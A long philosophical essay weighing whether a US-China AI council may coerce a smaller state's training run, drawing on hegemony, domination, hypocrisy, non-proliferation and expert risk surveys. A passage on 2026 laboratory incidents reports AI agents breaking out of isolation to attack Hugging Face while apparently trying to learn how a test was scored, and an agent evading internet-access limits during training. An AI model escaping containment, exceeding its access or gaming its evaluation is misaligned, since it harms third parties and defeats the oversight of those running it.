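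Those who profit from a risky activity owe something towards its costs even if they did not start it. The duties therefore extend beyond the two powers, for instance to the Netherlands, whose makers of chip machinery have profited from AI. Profit is also a reason not to let the largest beneficiaries set the limit. A rule that stops newcomers but leaves existing models on the market would be worth a great deal to the companies that own those models, so their governments are not neutral judges of where the limit should be.

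Powerful states do not always accept heavier duties. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that bound rich countries without setting commitments for developing ones. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted five months later, was such a treaty, and the United States never ratified it.

### From a duty to a right

The best argument that heavier duties bring extra rights is that a duty includes the powers needed to perform it. A parent who must keep a child safe may tell the child when to come home. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in 1949, after the murder of the UN mediator Folke Bernadotte in Jerusalem. It held that the UN had whatever powers were essential to its duties, including some not stated in the Charter. It also held that the UN could claim compensation from a non-member state, because the fifty founding states represented the vast majority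 of the international community.

This precedent is more useful to a broad coalition than to a Council of two. The UN received its duties from its members, whereas the United States and China would assign duties to themselves and then derive powers from them. The precedent also concerns a power to claim compensation, which is much weaker than a power to forbid or to attack.

To have a right to coerce N, the powers would still have to meet three requirements. First, they must satisfy the conditions of the argument from risk, which concern N's conduct and are the same for any enforcer. Second, they must be the right ones to act, either because other states have given them the task or because nobody else can do it in time. Third, someone must be able to keep them within limits. Their special position helps only with the second requirement, and only where speed and strength matter.

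### Legalised hegemony and its outlaws

Strong states have nevertheless written their superiority into law many times. Gerry Simpson calls this pattern legalised hegemony in *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (2004). Under it, a few strong states treat one another roughly as equals, and weaker states accept that this group has special privileges and duties. He traces the pattern from the Congress of Vienna in 1815 to the founding of the UN in 1945.

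Weaker states have sometimes refused to accept legalised hegemony. At the Hague conference of 1907, some of the great powers backed a world court on which eight states would always have a judge while the rest took turns. Ruy Barbosa, Brazil's delegate, led the resistance, and the plan collapsed because governments could not agree on how to choose the judges. The proposed Executive Council also depends on weaker states' acceptance. Until they give it, the hegemony that its draft provides for would not be legalised.

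Simpson also describes how great powers treat some states as outlaws and deny them the full protection of the law. Austria, Prussia and Russia declared at Troppau in 1820 that a state whose government changed through revolution would lose its place in the European alliance, and that they would bring it back by force if necessary. Austrian troops marched into Naples the following year. Nineteenth-century European lawyers classed China as less than fully civilised, and Western governments ran their own courts in China for about a century. In both cases the stronger states claimed to be defending order, and they judged other states largely by what kind of state they were.

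Simpson distinguishes three kinds of equality between states: equality before a court, an equal part in making the law, and an equal right to exist under a government of one's own choosing. Legalised hegemony mainly reduces a weak state's part in making the law. An outlaw state also loses some of its protection from attack. Country N would lose both lawmaking power and protection, because it has no seat on the Council and would be exposed to Protective Actions.

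The draft agreement improves on Troppau because it would single N out for what it does, so a monarchy and a republic would both be safe if they observed the limit. But Article II also presumes a motive on N's part, whereas inspectors can establish only that N trained a model above the limit without permission. And unless the coalition treated its allies' training runs the same way, "dangerous project" would soon come to mean a project of a disfavoured country.

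### The benevolent enforcer

Suppose the coalition gives N's hospitals computing time, approves most of N's requests and never attacks anyone. Philosophers in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome, would still say that N is not free. Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that freedom means the absence of domination, and that people are dominated when someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if he never uses it, as a gentle master may never use his power over a slave. Pettit extended the idea to relations between states in "A Republican Law of Peoples" (2010).

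Smith (2013), in *A Leap into Darkness*, imagines farm workers who sleep in a fortified building. A man in a sealed office opens the only door by pressing a red button. In one version he lets everyone out every morning. In another he makes them dance first, and in a third he makes them exercise for their health. Smith thinks the man dominates the workers in all three, because he alone decides which version they live in. In a fourth version he opens the door only when it is safe outside, and the workers can vote to replace him. They are much freer in this version, although the door may stay shut just as often.

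Smith adds that people adapt to power, so counting actual interventions underestimates its effects. N's universities might close their AI departments before anyone asked them to, and its ministers might stop proposing amendments they expected the Council to dislike. The regime might then seem hardly coercive, because there would be no sanctions or air strikes to count.

A defender of the Council can reply that the United States and China are already able to bomb N without any treaty, and that the draft would at least attach some conditions to the use of that ability. This is a good reply, but the draft would also remove a restraint. In the passage that Smith quotes, Pettit describes the most complete kind of domination as power that its holder can use without penalty or fear of retaliation. At present, an American strike on N might provoke a hostile Chinese response, and a Chinese strike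 might provoke an American one. Under Article XII, the other parties would promise not to retaliate. Rivalry between strong states gives weak ones some protection. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, argues that competition between Washington and Beijing may limit collusion and give countries like India leverage.

The objection has limits. Smith treats domination as a wrong that always counts, but something worse could still outweigh it. And Pettit is mainly concerned with states that represent their people. If N is a dictatorship, its people are already dominated, and their complaint against the Council is that it would dominate them too.

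### Domination by an AI project

A republican might support the limit because whoever controlled a superintelligence could dominate everyone else, and no foreign voter could remove them. Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni argue in "What Is a Free State?" (2016) that free states need international institutions to protect them from kinds of domination they can't resist alone. If so, even N might be freer with an institution that controls AI than without one.

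How far this helps the coalition depends on what N's run could do. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, told the Security Council that frontier AI threatens the world with catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. Concentration of power plainly involves domination. Loss of control is harder to classify, because domination normally requires an agent with a will of its own. A hurricane, for example, can kill people without dominating them. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system would be more like such an agent or more like a hurricane, though most people would want protection from loss of control either way.

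N's medical model would probably not let N's government give orders to anyone abroad. N does expose foreigners to a risk they cannot refuse, which is a kind of arbitrary power, but its own scientists estimate that the risk is small. The argument from domination is therefore much stronger against a project that might give someone control of a superintelligence than against every training run above 10^24 FLOP. It also applies first to the United States and China. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at a summit in Barbados in November that the capacity to weaponise AI lies with two countries and a limited number of companies, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Even if the world needs protection from N, that need does not justify accepting protectors the world cannot remove.

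### Checks that would answer the objection

Pettit's test in *On the People's Terms* (2012) is whether people can see a decision that goes against them as bad luck in a process they share in controlling, and not as the will of a master. If the process passes this test, N could lose an argument about its data centre without being dominated.

Publishing reasons and holding hearings would be useful but would not pass this test. The man with the red button could listen to the workers, explain himself and still keep the door shut. A court that could suspend the Council's decisions would do more, since N would no longer depend on the Council's goodwill in a particular dispute. But the Council could still amend the agreement that the judges apply.

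N and states like it therefore need some control over the rules and over who enforces them. The way governments eventually resolved the dispute of 1907 suggests a method. When they created a world court in 1920, they required each judge to win a majority in separate votes of the League of Nations' Council, where the great powers had permanent seats, and its Assembly, where every member had a vote. An AI agreement could require similar double approval to change the threshold or appoint the Technical Body. Two founders could not then lower the threshold by themselves, and small states could not outvote the countries where most of the computing power is.

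A vote restrains a superpower only if the superpower loses something when it is outvoted. This is possible with chips because the embargo on N depends on a few suppliers, above all the Dutch company ASML. If the embargo lapsed every year unless an assembly renewed it, and the Netherlands kept its export laws in line with the vote, Washington and Beijing would need other countries' support to continue the embargo. If they lost the vote, they could still refuse to sell N their own chips, but they could not so easily cut it off from the whole market.

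Missiles are different because no assembly can take them away. Other states could withdraw their permission for attacks and their promise not to retaliate, which would discourage attacks on N but would not make N secure. Outside control can therefore largely answer the objection from domination for an embargo, but only partly for a standing power to attack.

Smith is pessimistic about reforms like these. He argues that the proposals he examines, from a federation of republics to a world state, either leave domination in place or cannot be reached without damaging just relations that already exist. Those who build better institutions may have to do wrong first and hope that success will justify it. The Council's founders could defend themselves the same way by promising to share power later, but that promise would be more credible if the treaty set a date for it.

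### Where governments stood in late 2026

By late November 2026, other governments had asked the United States and China to do more about AI but had not given them the job of policing it. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two countries' September announcements of their own arrangement, which Washington calls a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and Beijing calls an AI dialogue. Both announcements describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither sets a limit on training or provides for enforcement against anyone. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count.

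Chinese and US officials both speak of their countries' special position. In May a Chinese spokesman referred to "two leading AI powers" that needed to improve AI governance together, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of "the responsibilities of leadership", as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. He also suggested, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, that later talks might cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. This seems to be the closest either side has come to restraining others, and it would concern terrorists more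 than countries like N.

Neither government was promising to run the world's AI policy. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a reporter asked on 28 September whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for global governance, and China's foreign ministry answered that the UN should be the main channel. This answer suits China, which has more support in the General Assembly than in Washington, but it is hard to reconcile with a Council of two.

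Many smaller countries want something broader. On 21 September Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), whose first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, and asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The United States, China, Britain and France were not among them, as Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The prime minister of the Netherlands, an important country in the chip trade, did sign. The signatories did not mention authorising anyone to attack if a threshold is crossed.

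At the summit in Barbados, Guterres urged governments to agree on a multilateral framework with independent oversight by the following year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Before the UN's first global dialogue on AI in July, which included all 193 member states, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A regime that restricted outsiders without helping them build capacity would ignore what many of them had asked for.

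On 19 November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. In the full text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they agreed that state consent and the immunities of state officials are "of paramount importance". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons, but did not mention AI.

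The reference to consent appears in a paragraph warning the International Criminal Court not to abuse its jurisdiction. None of the three countries belongs to that court, which issued an arrest warrant for President Putin in 2023. The presidents were defending officials like themselves, so the paragraph is not a general promise to leave non-members of treaties alone. N could still quote it to them. If a court needs a state's consent to try its officials, it is hard to see why two other states should need no consent to destroy its data centre. The powers could reply that stopping a dangerous training run is more urgent than holding a trial, but their justification would then be the danger rather than their status as great powers.

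## Enforcers who do what they forbid

N could also point out that American and Chinese companies have trained far larger models than the one it wants. If those companies carry on while their governments forbid N to start, N will say that nobody may forbid what they do themselves. The law has a version of this complaint in the clean-hands defence, which lets a court refuse to help a claimant who has behaved badly in the same matter.

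The complaint combines four claims:

- The enforcer is a hypocrite.
- The enforcer has no standing to blame N, meaning that it isn't entitled to blame N even if N deserves blame.
- The enforcer helped create the danger.
- The enforcer's conduct shows that the rule serves its own interests and not everyone's safety.

Some of these can be true without the others. A reformed smuggler who now inspects cargo is not a hypocrite, though he may have taught many others at the port to smuggle. An inspector who has never smuggled anything may still enforce the rules mainly to protect his brother's shop.

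### Who may blame N

G. A. Cohen's *Casting the First Stone* (2006) opens with an Israeli ambassador who said that no grievance could justify deliberately targeting civilians. Cohen asked who is in a position to say this, which is a separate question from whether it is true. Todd (2019), in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*, quotes the two retorts Cohen distinguished. "Look who's talking" means the critic has done something similar or worse. "You're involved in it yourself" means the critic shares responsibility for the act he condemns. For example, a Nazi officer can't condemn a subordinate for obeying his orders, though the rest of us can.

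N could use both retorts. The powers' companies have trained bigger models, and N's engineers may have learned their methods from American papers and bought their chips from an American company.

Most philosophers in this debate agree that hypocrites lose their standing to blame others, but they disagree about why. R. Jay Wallace argued in 2010 that blaming someone commits you to examining your own conduct. A hypocrite doesn't do this. He shields himself from the disapproval he directs at others, and so treats his own interests as more important than theirs. Macalester Bell objects that we don't usually think people lose their standing when they blame in a petty or arrogant way. Fritz and Miller, in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, answer that hypocrisy is different from these faults because a hypocrite is disposed to blame others but not himself, with no justifiable reason for the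 difference. He therefore rejects the moral equality that gives anyone a right to blame, and forfeits his own right.

Todd thinks that what people have done matters less than what they are committed to. He describes three shop owners who are furious about shoplifters. One shoplifts from other shops. Another has set out to do so several times, but his car broke down or the shop was shut. The third would like to but has no way of getting there. Todd thinks none of them has standing, because none really cares about the rule, and the difference between them is luck.

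On any of these views, Washington and Beijing could recover their standing by stopping their own large training runs and admitting that the earlier ones were dangerous too. On Todd's view, N's standing is also open to question. If N would have built the world's largest models had it been able to buy enough chips, it resembles the third shop owner. *Casting the first stone: did Cohen have standing to condemn Israel's condemnation of terrorism?* argues that Cohen himself lacked standing. Two governments could trade such charges for years without discussing whether N's run is safe.

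A charge of hypocrisy also doesn't specify how the powers should become consistent. They could drop the limit and let every country race, which would leave the people at risk worse off. *Limitations of hypocrisy as a strategy of critique in international politics* makes the related complaint that the charge puts the powerful state and its consistency back at the centre of moral concern.

### From blaming to stopping

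Losing the right to blame others for a harm doesn't automatically remove the right to prevent it. A man who smokes in bed, for example, may still pull his neighbour's child out of a fire. The child's father can tell him not to lecture anyone about fire safety, but can't object to the rescue on the ground that the rescuer is careless too.

Nili calls this the inaction puzzle in *Waving the Banner of Democracy*. If a government ought not to sell arms to a brutal dictatorship, it is hard to see why brutality by the government's own police should weaken that duty. Nili allows that hypocrisy can count against a policy, but holds that stronger reasons may override this objection. He quotes Cécile Fabre's view that American administrations lack the standing to condemn Cuba's human rights record because of how the American penal system treats African Americans. Even if Fabre is right about condemnation,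 that does not settle whether a measure that would protect Cubans is wrong.

The clean-hands defence doesn't close this gap. Herstein argues that, like the reply "you too", it deprives a wrongdoer's complaint of force without making it false. When a court turns away a dishonest claimant, he usually bears the loss. But if the world rejected a hypocritical enforcer, much of the loss could fall on people in Peru or Kenya who have never trained a large model and who have a claim to protection whatever the enforcer has done.

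A hypocritical enforcer is in a much weaker position once the danger has passed, because punishment requires a kind of authority that prevention might not. In *Standing to punish*, Vogt (2024) treats standing as a power to change what other people are obliged to do. An offender may owe his victim an apology before any trial, but he has no duty to go to prison until a court sentences him. Vogt doubts that we can separate a state's standing to punish from the legitimacy of its law. If N's run ended harmlessly and the coalition then froze N's assets for ten years as a lesson, it would need standing to punish. To disable the run while it was still dangerous, the coalition might need only the argument from risk.

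### When the enforcer could stop instead

An enforcer's own conduct matters most to the test of necessity. Force is necessary only if no less harmful means would avert the danger. Discussions of this test are usually about what else the enforcer could do to the target, such as imposing sanctions. But an enforcer that is adding to the danger could also reduce it by changing its own conduct.

Suppose N began its training run because it feared depending on American and Chinese models, and it credibly offers to cancel the run if both powers stop theirs. If the two powers bomb the data centre instead, they can't claim they had no alternative, and they would be killing people to keep their own projects going.

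Suppose instead that N would carry on whatever the powers did. Their restraint would then not remove the danger from N, so the test of necessity would not rule out stopping N. The danger from the powers' own projects also doesn't make N's run much less important. If those projects carried a 20% chance of global catastrophe over the next decade, and N's run carried the 1% chance the powers estimate, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would be 80% without N's run and 79.2% with it. Stopping N would remove 0.8 percentage points of risk, compared with 1 point if the powers' projects carried no risk. Reckless powers can therefore have a strong reason to stop N, though they have a far stronger reason to stop their own projects.

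### The non-proliferation bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the most important existing case of states forbidding others to have what they themselves keep. It recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise in Article VI that every party will negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found unanimously that states must complete these negotiations as well as hold them, but it set no deadline, and advisory opinions don't bind states.

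The treaty originally ran for 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, so the states without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let it lapse if the five did not disarm. American and Russian arsenals are far smaller than at their Cold War peak, but all five states still have nuclear weapons three decades after the extension.

India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it broke no promise under the treaty by building a bomb. After India's tests in 1998, Jaswant Singh, then an adviser to the prime minister, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". He had a point about the treaty's cut-off date, which rewards countries for having tested early. In 2008 the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to let its members sell civilian nuclear technology to India. Countries that had given up the bomb partly to get such technology could fairly ask what they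 had gained from their restraint. The exception for India is good evidence that the powers relax the rules for states they want as partners.

At the treaty's Review Conference in May 2026, governments failed to agree on an outcome for the third time in a row. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), later drafts weakened the section on disarmament by dropping both criticism of growing arsenals and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely doesn't mean possessing the weapons indefinitely. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) criticizes the five nuclear-armed states for intransigence. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, found strong verbal support for the treaty but weak follow-through.

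Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) names the conflict over Iran as the primary reason the conference failed. Delegates could not agree on a paragraph about Iran's failure to meet its obligations. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the conference's president called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", but that doesn't show that the five states' unkept promises to disarm caused it.

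The quarrel between the American and Iranian delegates better illustrates the clean-hands objection. According to the United Nations, the American called Iran a prolific violator of the treaty that had enriched uranium to levels with no civilian purpose. The Iranian replied that two states with nuclear weapons had attacked his country, and that the United States, Britain and France were violating the treaty by keeping their arsenals. Both could have been right, because an American failure to disarm would not show that Iran had given inspectors the access it owed them.

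Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the nuclear-weapon states after the conference that non-proliferation and disarmament are "two sides of the same coin". She thought they were wrong to expect others to keep their promises whether or not they kept their own. How far one side's breach releases the other from its duty depends on where that duty comes from. If a country's only reason not to build a bomb were its bargain with the five, a serious breach by them would weaken that reason. But the country also has a duty not to endanger its neighbours, most of which have no nuclear weapons and have broken no promise. Similarly, the powers' recklessness weakens any claim that N owes them restraint in return for theirs, but N still has its duty to everyone else.

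An AI regime would share the treaty's main weakness if the first builders kept their advantage in return for a promise with no deadline. But the nuclear powers have two excuses that AI builders lack. Most members without nuclear weapons accepted the unequal terms when they joined, whereas N has agreed to nothing. A nuclear power can also say that giving up its bombs while its rivals keep theirs would leave it exposed, but a superintelligence that nobody can control would not protect the country that built it. The powers therefore have no comparable reason to keep building if they believe their own warnings, and they weaken their case against N if they doubt the warnings enough to continue.

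### Two regimes for AI

The 2025 draft agreement mostly avoids hypocrisy, because its limit of 10^24 FLOP would apply to American and Chinese companies too. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead in AI among the plan's drawbacks. The enforcers' willingness to give up so much would be fairly good evidence that they aren't just protecting their industries, though they would keep their existing models.

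The equality might not last. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders may one day fear a secret project so much that they consider abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. The United States and China would be by far the best placed to do so. A country that had given up its chips would then have no AI programme of its own and no protection from theirs.

Under the alternative regime, the powers would keep training larger models while denying chips to others and perhaps sabotaging their projects. No treaty provides for this, though US chip export controls are a partial step towards it. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports Pakistan's warning to the UN Security Council that governments must not use safety as a way to keep technology from other countries.

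N can learn something about the powers' motives from which regime they choose. Suppose N initially thinks the powers are equally likely to sincerely fear AI or to want to protect their lead, and that sincere powers would stop their own largest runs 80% of the time and self-interested ones 10% of the time. N should then be 89% confident that the powers are sincere if they stop, and 18% confident if they continue.

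The powers can reasonably object to this inference that a frightened government may keep building because its rival will not stop. If even sincere powers would keep building 70% of the time for this reason, N's confidence should fall only to 44%. But two governments that run an enforcement regime together can't rely on this excuse for long, because if they can agree to inspect data centres all over the world and to attack N's, they can agree to inspect each other's.

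A warning can also be true even if whoever gives it has bad motives. A water company may exaggerate the danger of private wells to win customers, but the wells may still contain arsenic. N has good reason to ask someone else to test the water, but no good reason to drink it untested.

### The laboratories in 2026

Some of the best evidence that advanced AI is dangerous has come from the enforcers' own companies. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in an investigation published in August that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying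 to learn how the test was scored.

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Roytburg reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Security Council on 23 September that the company had slowed down before and would do so again. According to the Press Trust of India, by 25 September OpenAI had announced another pause for its most capable models, after an agent got round the limits on its internet access during training.

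These pauses count in OpenAI's favour, and they make it harder for any company to claim that competition leaves it no choice. But OpenAI itself judged the danger and decided when to resume in August. If agents from a laboratory in N had broken into an American company, N would want the same chance to stop, investigate and start again, and it should get that chance if it lets outsiders investigate as openly as OpenAI did. Under Article XII, however, a coalition member might treat the same incident as evidence of a project it could sabotage.

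A company's carelessness doesn't automatically make its government a hypocrite, and the US government did not order the attack on Hugging Face. But it has the authority to regulate OpenAI, and N's government could hardly excuse a dangerous run by saying a private company was responsible. The day after Altman spoke, President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". A government that takes this view of its own companies has little standing to blame N for lax regulation.

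The break-in also shows how much an outsider could lose by depending on the builders. Roytburg reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the Security Council that his team had tried to defend itself with closed American models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the team used an open Chinese model. If the powers kept the strongest systems for themselves, N might have no such alternative when one of those systems attacked its hospitals.

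### When an unequal rule is defensible

The best defence of letting the powers build what they forbid others to build is that fewer builders may mean less risk. On Fritz and Miller's account, a hypocrite has no justifiable reason for treating himself differently, and a real reduction in danger could be such a reason. We already accept some rules of this kind, such as those that let hospitals keep radioactive material that their patients may not keep at home.

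This defence can be tested on the earlier example, in which two powers each have a 10% yearly chance of an unsafe project and eighteen other states each have a 0.5% chance. If all twenty build, the chance of a safe year is about 74%. If only the two powers build, it rises to 81%. But the gain disappears if racing each other raises each power's yearly risk to about 14%. An unequal rule therefore needs strict limits on the states it allows to build. Stopping all twenty would be safer still, so a defender of the rule has to explain why any state should build.

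The powers might argue that because they will never accept an equal halt, an unequal one is the best available. Cohen gave a good answer to this kind of argument in his 1991 lecture "Incentives, Inequality, and Community". He imagined a kidnapper who reasons that children should be with their parents, that this child will not be returned unless the parents pay, and that the parents should therefore pay. A friend of the family could offer the same argument as sound advice, but the kidnapper can't use it to justify his demand, because he is the one refusing to return the child without a ransom. Similarly, Norway might advise N to accept an unequal limit because nothing better is available, but Washington and Beijing can't justify the limit to N that way while they are the ones refusing an equal one.

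A more respectable explanation is that the world needs a few builders of advanced AI, perhaps to learn how to control it or to defend against secret projects. Smallpox is a precedent. In 1978, after the disease had disappeared in nature, the virus infected and killed a woman who worked above a laboratory in Birmingham, England. Other laboratories then destroyed their stocks or handed them over, and since the 1980s only one American and one Russian laboratory have officially held the virus. The World Health Organization inspects both, and its advisory committee reviews their research with the virus.

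An unequal AI rule could be fair on similar terms. The builders would have to get outsiders' approval for each large project, meet at least the safety standard that N failed, share the medical benefits, and pay for any damage their systems did abroad. Even then, other countries should insist on an end date that the builders can't postpone alone. The World Health Assembly recommended destroying the last smallpox stocks in June 1999, but it later postponed this, and both laboratories still have them.

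## Reasonable disagreement about catastrophic AI risk

Suppose the enforcing powers put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% and state N's scientists put it at 0.001%, though both groups have read the same research and nobody is lying. Even if the enforcers had spotless records, they would be making N live by their estimate. Many political philosophers think that honest disagreement of this kind limits what one side may force on the other.

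In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls gave the best-known account of reasonable disagreement. He thought that free people who reason carefully would still disagree about important questions, and he called the causes the burdens of judgment. The evidence may be complex and conflicting. People who agree about what matters may weigh it differently. Concepts are vague at the edges, and people's experience affects how they read the evidence. There may be good moral reasons on both sides, and no society can make room for every value. Most of these burdens apply to N's run. A safety engineer who has spent years watching models cheat on tests will probably read the evidence differently from a doctor whose patients die waiting for a diagnosis. "Superintelligence" is also vague enough that the engineer and the doctor may be estimating the chances of different things.

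Rawls concluded from this that coercive political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can be expected to endorse. He counted people as reasonable, even if they were mistaken, when they offer others fair terms, keep to those terms if others do, and accept that honest people may disagree with them. Reasonable citizens need not agree about every law. A driver who voted against a speed limit can still accept the constitution under which parliament passed it. But Rawls also thought that when citizens argue about constitutional essentials, they should rely on scientific conclusions only where these are uncontroversial. The estimate behind the training limit is controversial, and N shares no constitution with the Council. If Rawls's principle applies between states, the coalition would struggle to justify coercing N.

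### Whether the principle applies between states

Rawls adapted it for international relations in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He imagined representatives of peoples, rather than of individuals, choosing principles for their dealings with one another. They would agree to respect each other's independence and equality, keep treaties, and fight only in self-defence or, in grave cases, to protect human rights. Liberal peoples would have to give even some undemocratic peoples reasons they could accept, provided those peoples were peaceful, respected basic human rights and consulted their members. N, as a democracy, would easily meet these conditions.

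Rawls did not extend this toleration to what he called outlaw states, such as those that go to war to advance their own interests. He thought liberal peoples should keep some nuclear weapons, partly to keep outlaw states from getting and using them. So he accepted an unequal rule about a dangerous technology, but he aimed it at aggressive states, and N has not attacked anyone.

Critics objected that Rawls gave peoples a standing that belongs to individuals. Kok-Chor Tan argued in *Toleration, Diversity, and Global Justice* (2000) that a liberal who tolerates an illiberal regime abandons the dissenters who live under it. If we owe justification to individuals, the coalition must justify the limit to N's 20 million people. But N must also justify its run to everyone else, because the run endangers them, and this puts N in a much weaker position than it would have under Rawls's view.

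The coalition could draw on Thomas Nagel to argue that it owes no special justification to the states it coerces. In "The Problem of Global Justice" (2005), he argued that a state owes such justification to those in whose name it makes laws and whom it expects to uphold them. Border guards keep foreigners out by force, but nobody asks the foreigners to accept the immigration law as their own, so Nagel thinks it is enough that the law does not violate their basic human rights. Arash Abizadeh replied in "Democratic Theory and Border Coercion" (2008) that a democracy must justify its border regime to everyone it coerces, including foreigners.

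Abizadeh's view seems to fit N better, since an air strike takes away far more than a refused visa does. Even on Nagel's view, the draft agreement would not count as mere border control, because its stated aim is the safety of all life on Earth and its parties expect outsiders to follow its rules indefinitely.

### What the experts say

The principle protects N only if informed people disagree. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its latest results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about a tenth replied. It asked them how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". On the general version of the question, the median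 answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled the answers to three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median doesn't show how widely researchers disagree. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reexamined the 1,321 answers from the 2023 round and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. The newer answers date from December 2024, before the break-in at Hugging Face. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to reply.

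The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked a different question and got much lower estimates. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026 about the likelihood of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Their answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves by 2030.

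| Median expert's probability of such a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures are compatible with those from AI Impacts. Humanity might be disempowered with few deaths, which would count in the AI Impacts survey but not in the Institute's. Some of the Institute's forecasters also expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

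Surveying experts can't supply knowledge that the experts lack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found too little evidence to tell reliably whether today's AI capabilities and tendencies will lead to a loss of control. It also found it difficult to say when a model becomes dangerous enough to justify mandatory safeguards, which is the point that a threshold of 10^24 FLOP is supposed to mark. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC in September that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". But International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes him as saying that nobody knows how to estimate it. AI systems can't settle the dispute either. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and got a median of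 10%, but thinks the models are probably repeating what people, including the surveyed experts, have already written.

Some specialists reject the forecasts more thoroughly. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, complains that the forecasts can't be proved or disproved. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a second doctorate in microbiology, doubts that an AI could easily produce a plague, because assembling a working virus depends on getting many physical steps right. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* contrasts their views with those of Nate Soares, MIRI's president, who considers human extinction the most likely outcome and suggests that an AI might assemble the virus itself in an automated laboratory. Xing's objection to the plague scenario is a good one, but it doesn't rule out other routes to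 disaster. Khlaaf's complaint also applies to N's scientists, because nobody can test a figure of 0.001% either.

### When, how likely, and what would help

Two people may give the same probability of catastrophe and still disagree about what to do this year if they expect advanced AI at different times. AI Impacts asked survey respondents when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The 2016 survey's answer was 2061, and the latest survey's was 2042. But when AI Impacts asked instead when all occupations could be automated, the answer was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of such framing effects, and of forecasters' tendency to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked.

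How fast AI advances now depends largely on whether AI can take over AI research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Hinton and the chief scientist of OpenAI, think it could, and that years of progress might then fit into months. Their argument depends on whether the supply of automated researchers grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. They measure this with a quantity r, which is above 1 if progress speeds up and below 1 if it fades. The estimates they cite for AI run from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

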